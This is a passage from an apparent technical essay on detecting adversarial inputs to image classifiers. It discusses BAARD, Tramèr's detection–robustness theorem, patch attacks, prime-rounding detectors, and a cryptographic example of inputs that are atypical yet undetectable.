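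In a related problem, detection can sometimes take much less computation than learning. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies hidden flaws that someone has planted in a model. For decision trees with uniformly distributed yes-or-no inputs, the defender only has to reject inputs that end up at a very deep leaf. A leaf ten questions down receives one clean input in 1,024, so this causes few false alarms. The check is much faster than learning the tree and needs no training examples. Like BAARD, it tests whether an input is typical, though it defends against a different kind of attacker.

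The theorem doesn't limit how well a detector can do in the grey-box setting, where attackers don't know about the detector, because the detector then has to catch only the inputs they actually produce. BAARD's good grey-box results against large changes are therefore consistent with the theorem.

**Attacks without a metric.** An adversarial patch changes the pixels in a small block by any amount. If we measure a patch's size by the number of pixels in its block, patch sizes don't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, an attacker can change two opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image with two 5 by 5 patches of 25 pixels each, but a single rectangular patch covering both corners would have to cover all 1,024 pixels. The search in the theorem could therefore reach images far outside the set for which the detector is robust.

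Against some other attackers, rejection can provably gain more than a factor of two. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Balcan and colleagues on attackers who can move an input's features only within a random subspace. Every classifier that must always answer is vulnerable to these attackers, but one that rejects inputs too far from their nearest neighbours can withstand them. This rule closely resembles BAARD's local check, so the check may work better against such attackers than against those with a small L∞ or L2 budget.

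### Do adversarial inputs lie away from the training data?

Chang and colleagues write that adversarial examples stay within the original input domain but leave the domain where the classifier is reliable. These claims can both be true if a four altered to be classified as a three still looks like a digit, but not like a three. They say only that such inputs are "often" further from their new neighbours than clean inputs are from theirs, so the premise allows for exceptions.

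Suppose first that a perfect test could recognise every unrealistic image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) defines a classifier's in-distribution robustness as the smallest change, r, that turns one realistic image into another with a different label. Replacing each input with the nearest realistic image before classifying it gives a robustness of at least r/2 against all changes, realistic or not. The proof again uses the triangle inequality. If an attacker changes an image of a four by less than r/2, the altered image is less than r/2 from the original, which is realistic. The realistic image nearest to the altered one is therefore less than r from the original and has the same label.

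This is a special case of the construction in Tramèr's theorem, with a detector that rejects everything unrealistic. The test protects an image only up to r, the distance to the nearest realistic image with the wrong label. If r is 0.3, even a perfect test for realism fails beyond 0.3.

The correct response in such a case depends on why the label changed. If the four has turned into a genuine three, the label "three" is right and the detector should accept it. If it is still a four, the classifier has misclassified a realistic image, and BAARD can catch the error only if the image looks unusual for a three. A sloppy four that resembles many training threes would pass. Preventing that error takes a better classifier, because a stricter check would also reject genuine threes.

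Real detectors also accept many images as typical threes when they are not. BAARD compares latent features, and an image with the features of a three may be very close to a four in pixels even if every real three is far away. BAARD's security therefore depends on the distance from a four to the nearest image it would accept as a three, whereas the premise covers only the distance to real threes.

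Designers still build detectors on this premise. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's neighbours in latent features with its neighbours after rounding each pixel to a nearby prime number. For example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41, depending on a secret bit. An attack moves the image close to examples of the wrong class in latent features, but often has less effect on its neighbours after rounding, so the two sets of neighbours should disagree in an unusual way.

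Kaul and colleagues call this inconsistency unavoidable and report strong results, including against adaptive attacks. However, their guarantee depends on the attack enlarging the two neighbourhoods by different amounts, and an attacker could look for changes that avoid this difference. Tramèr's test also applies, since full robustness at 8/255 would imply that a classifier robust at 4/255 exists.

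An input that could never occur naturally can still be impossible to detect with any practical test. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which every natural input contains its label twice, once in plain form and once encrypted. The attacker encrypts one label and writes a random one beside it. When the two differ, the input could never occur naturally, but detecting the mismatch requires either having the key or breaking the encryption. The example rules out a general proof that atypical inputs must be detectable in practice. It doesn't show that attacks on images are equally well hidden, because photographs contain no such encryption.
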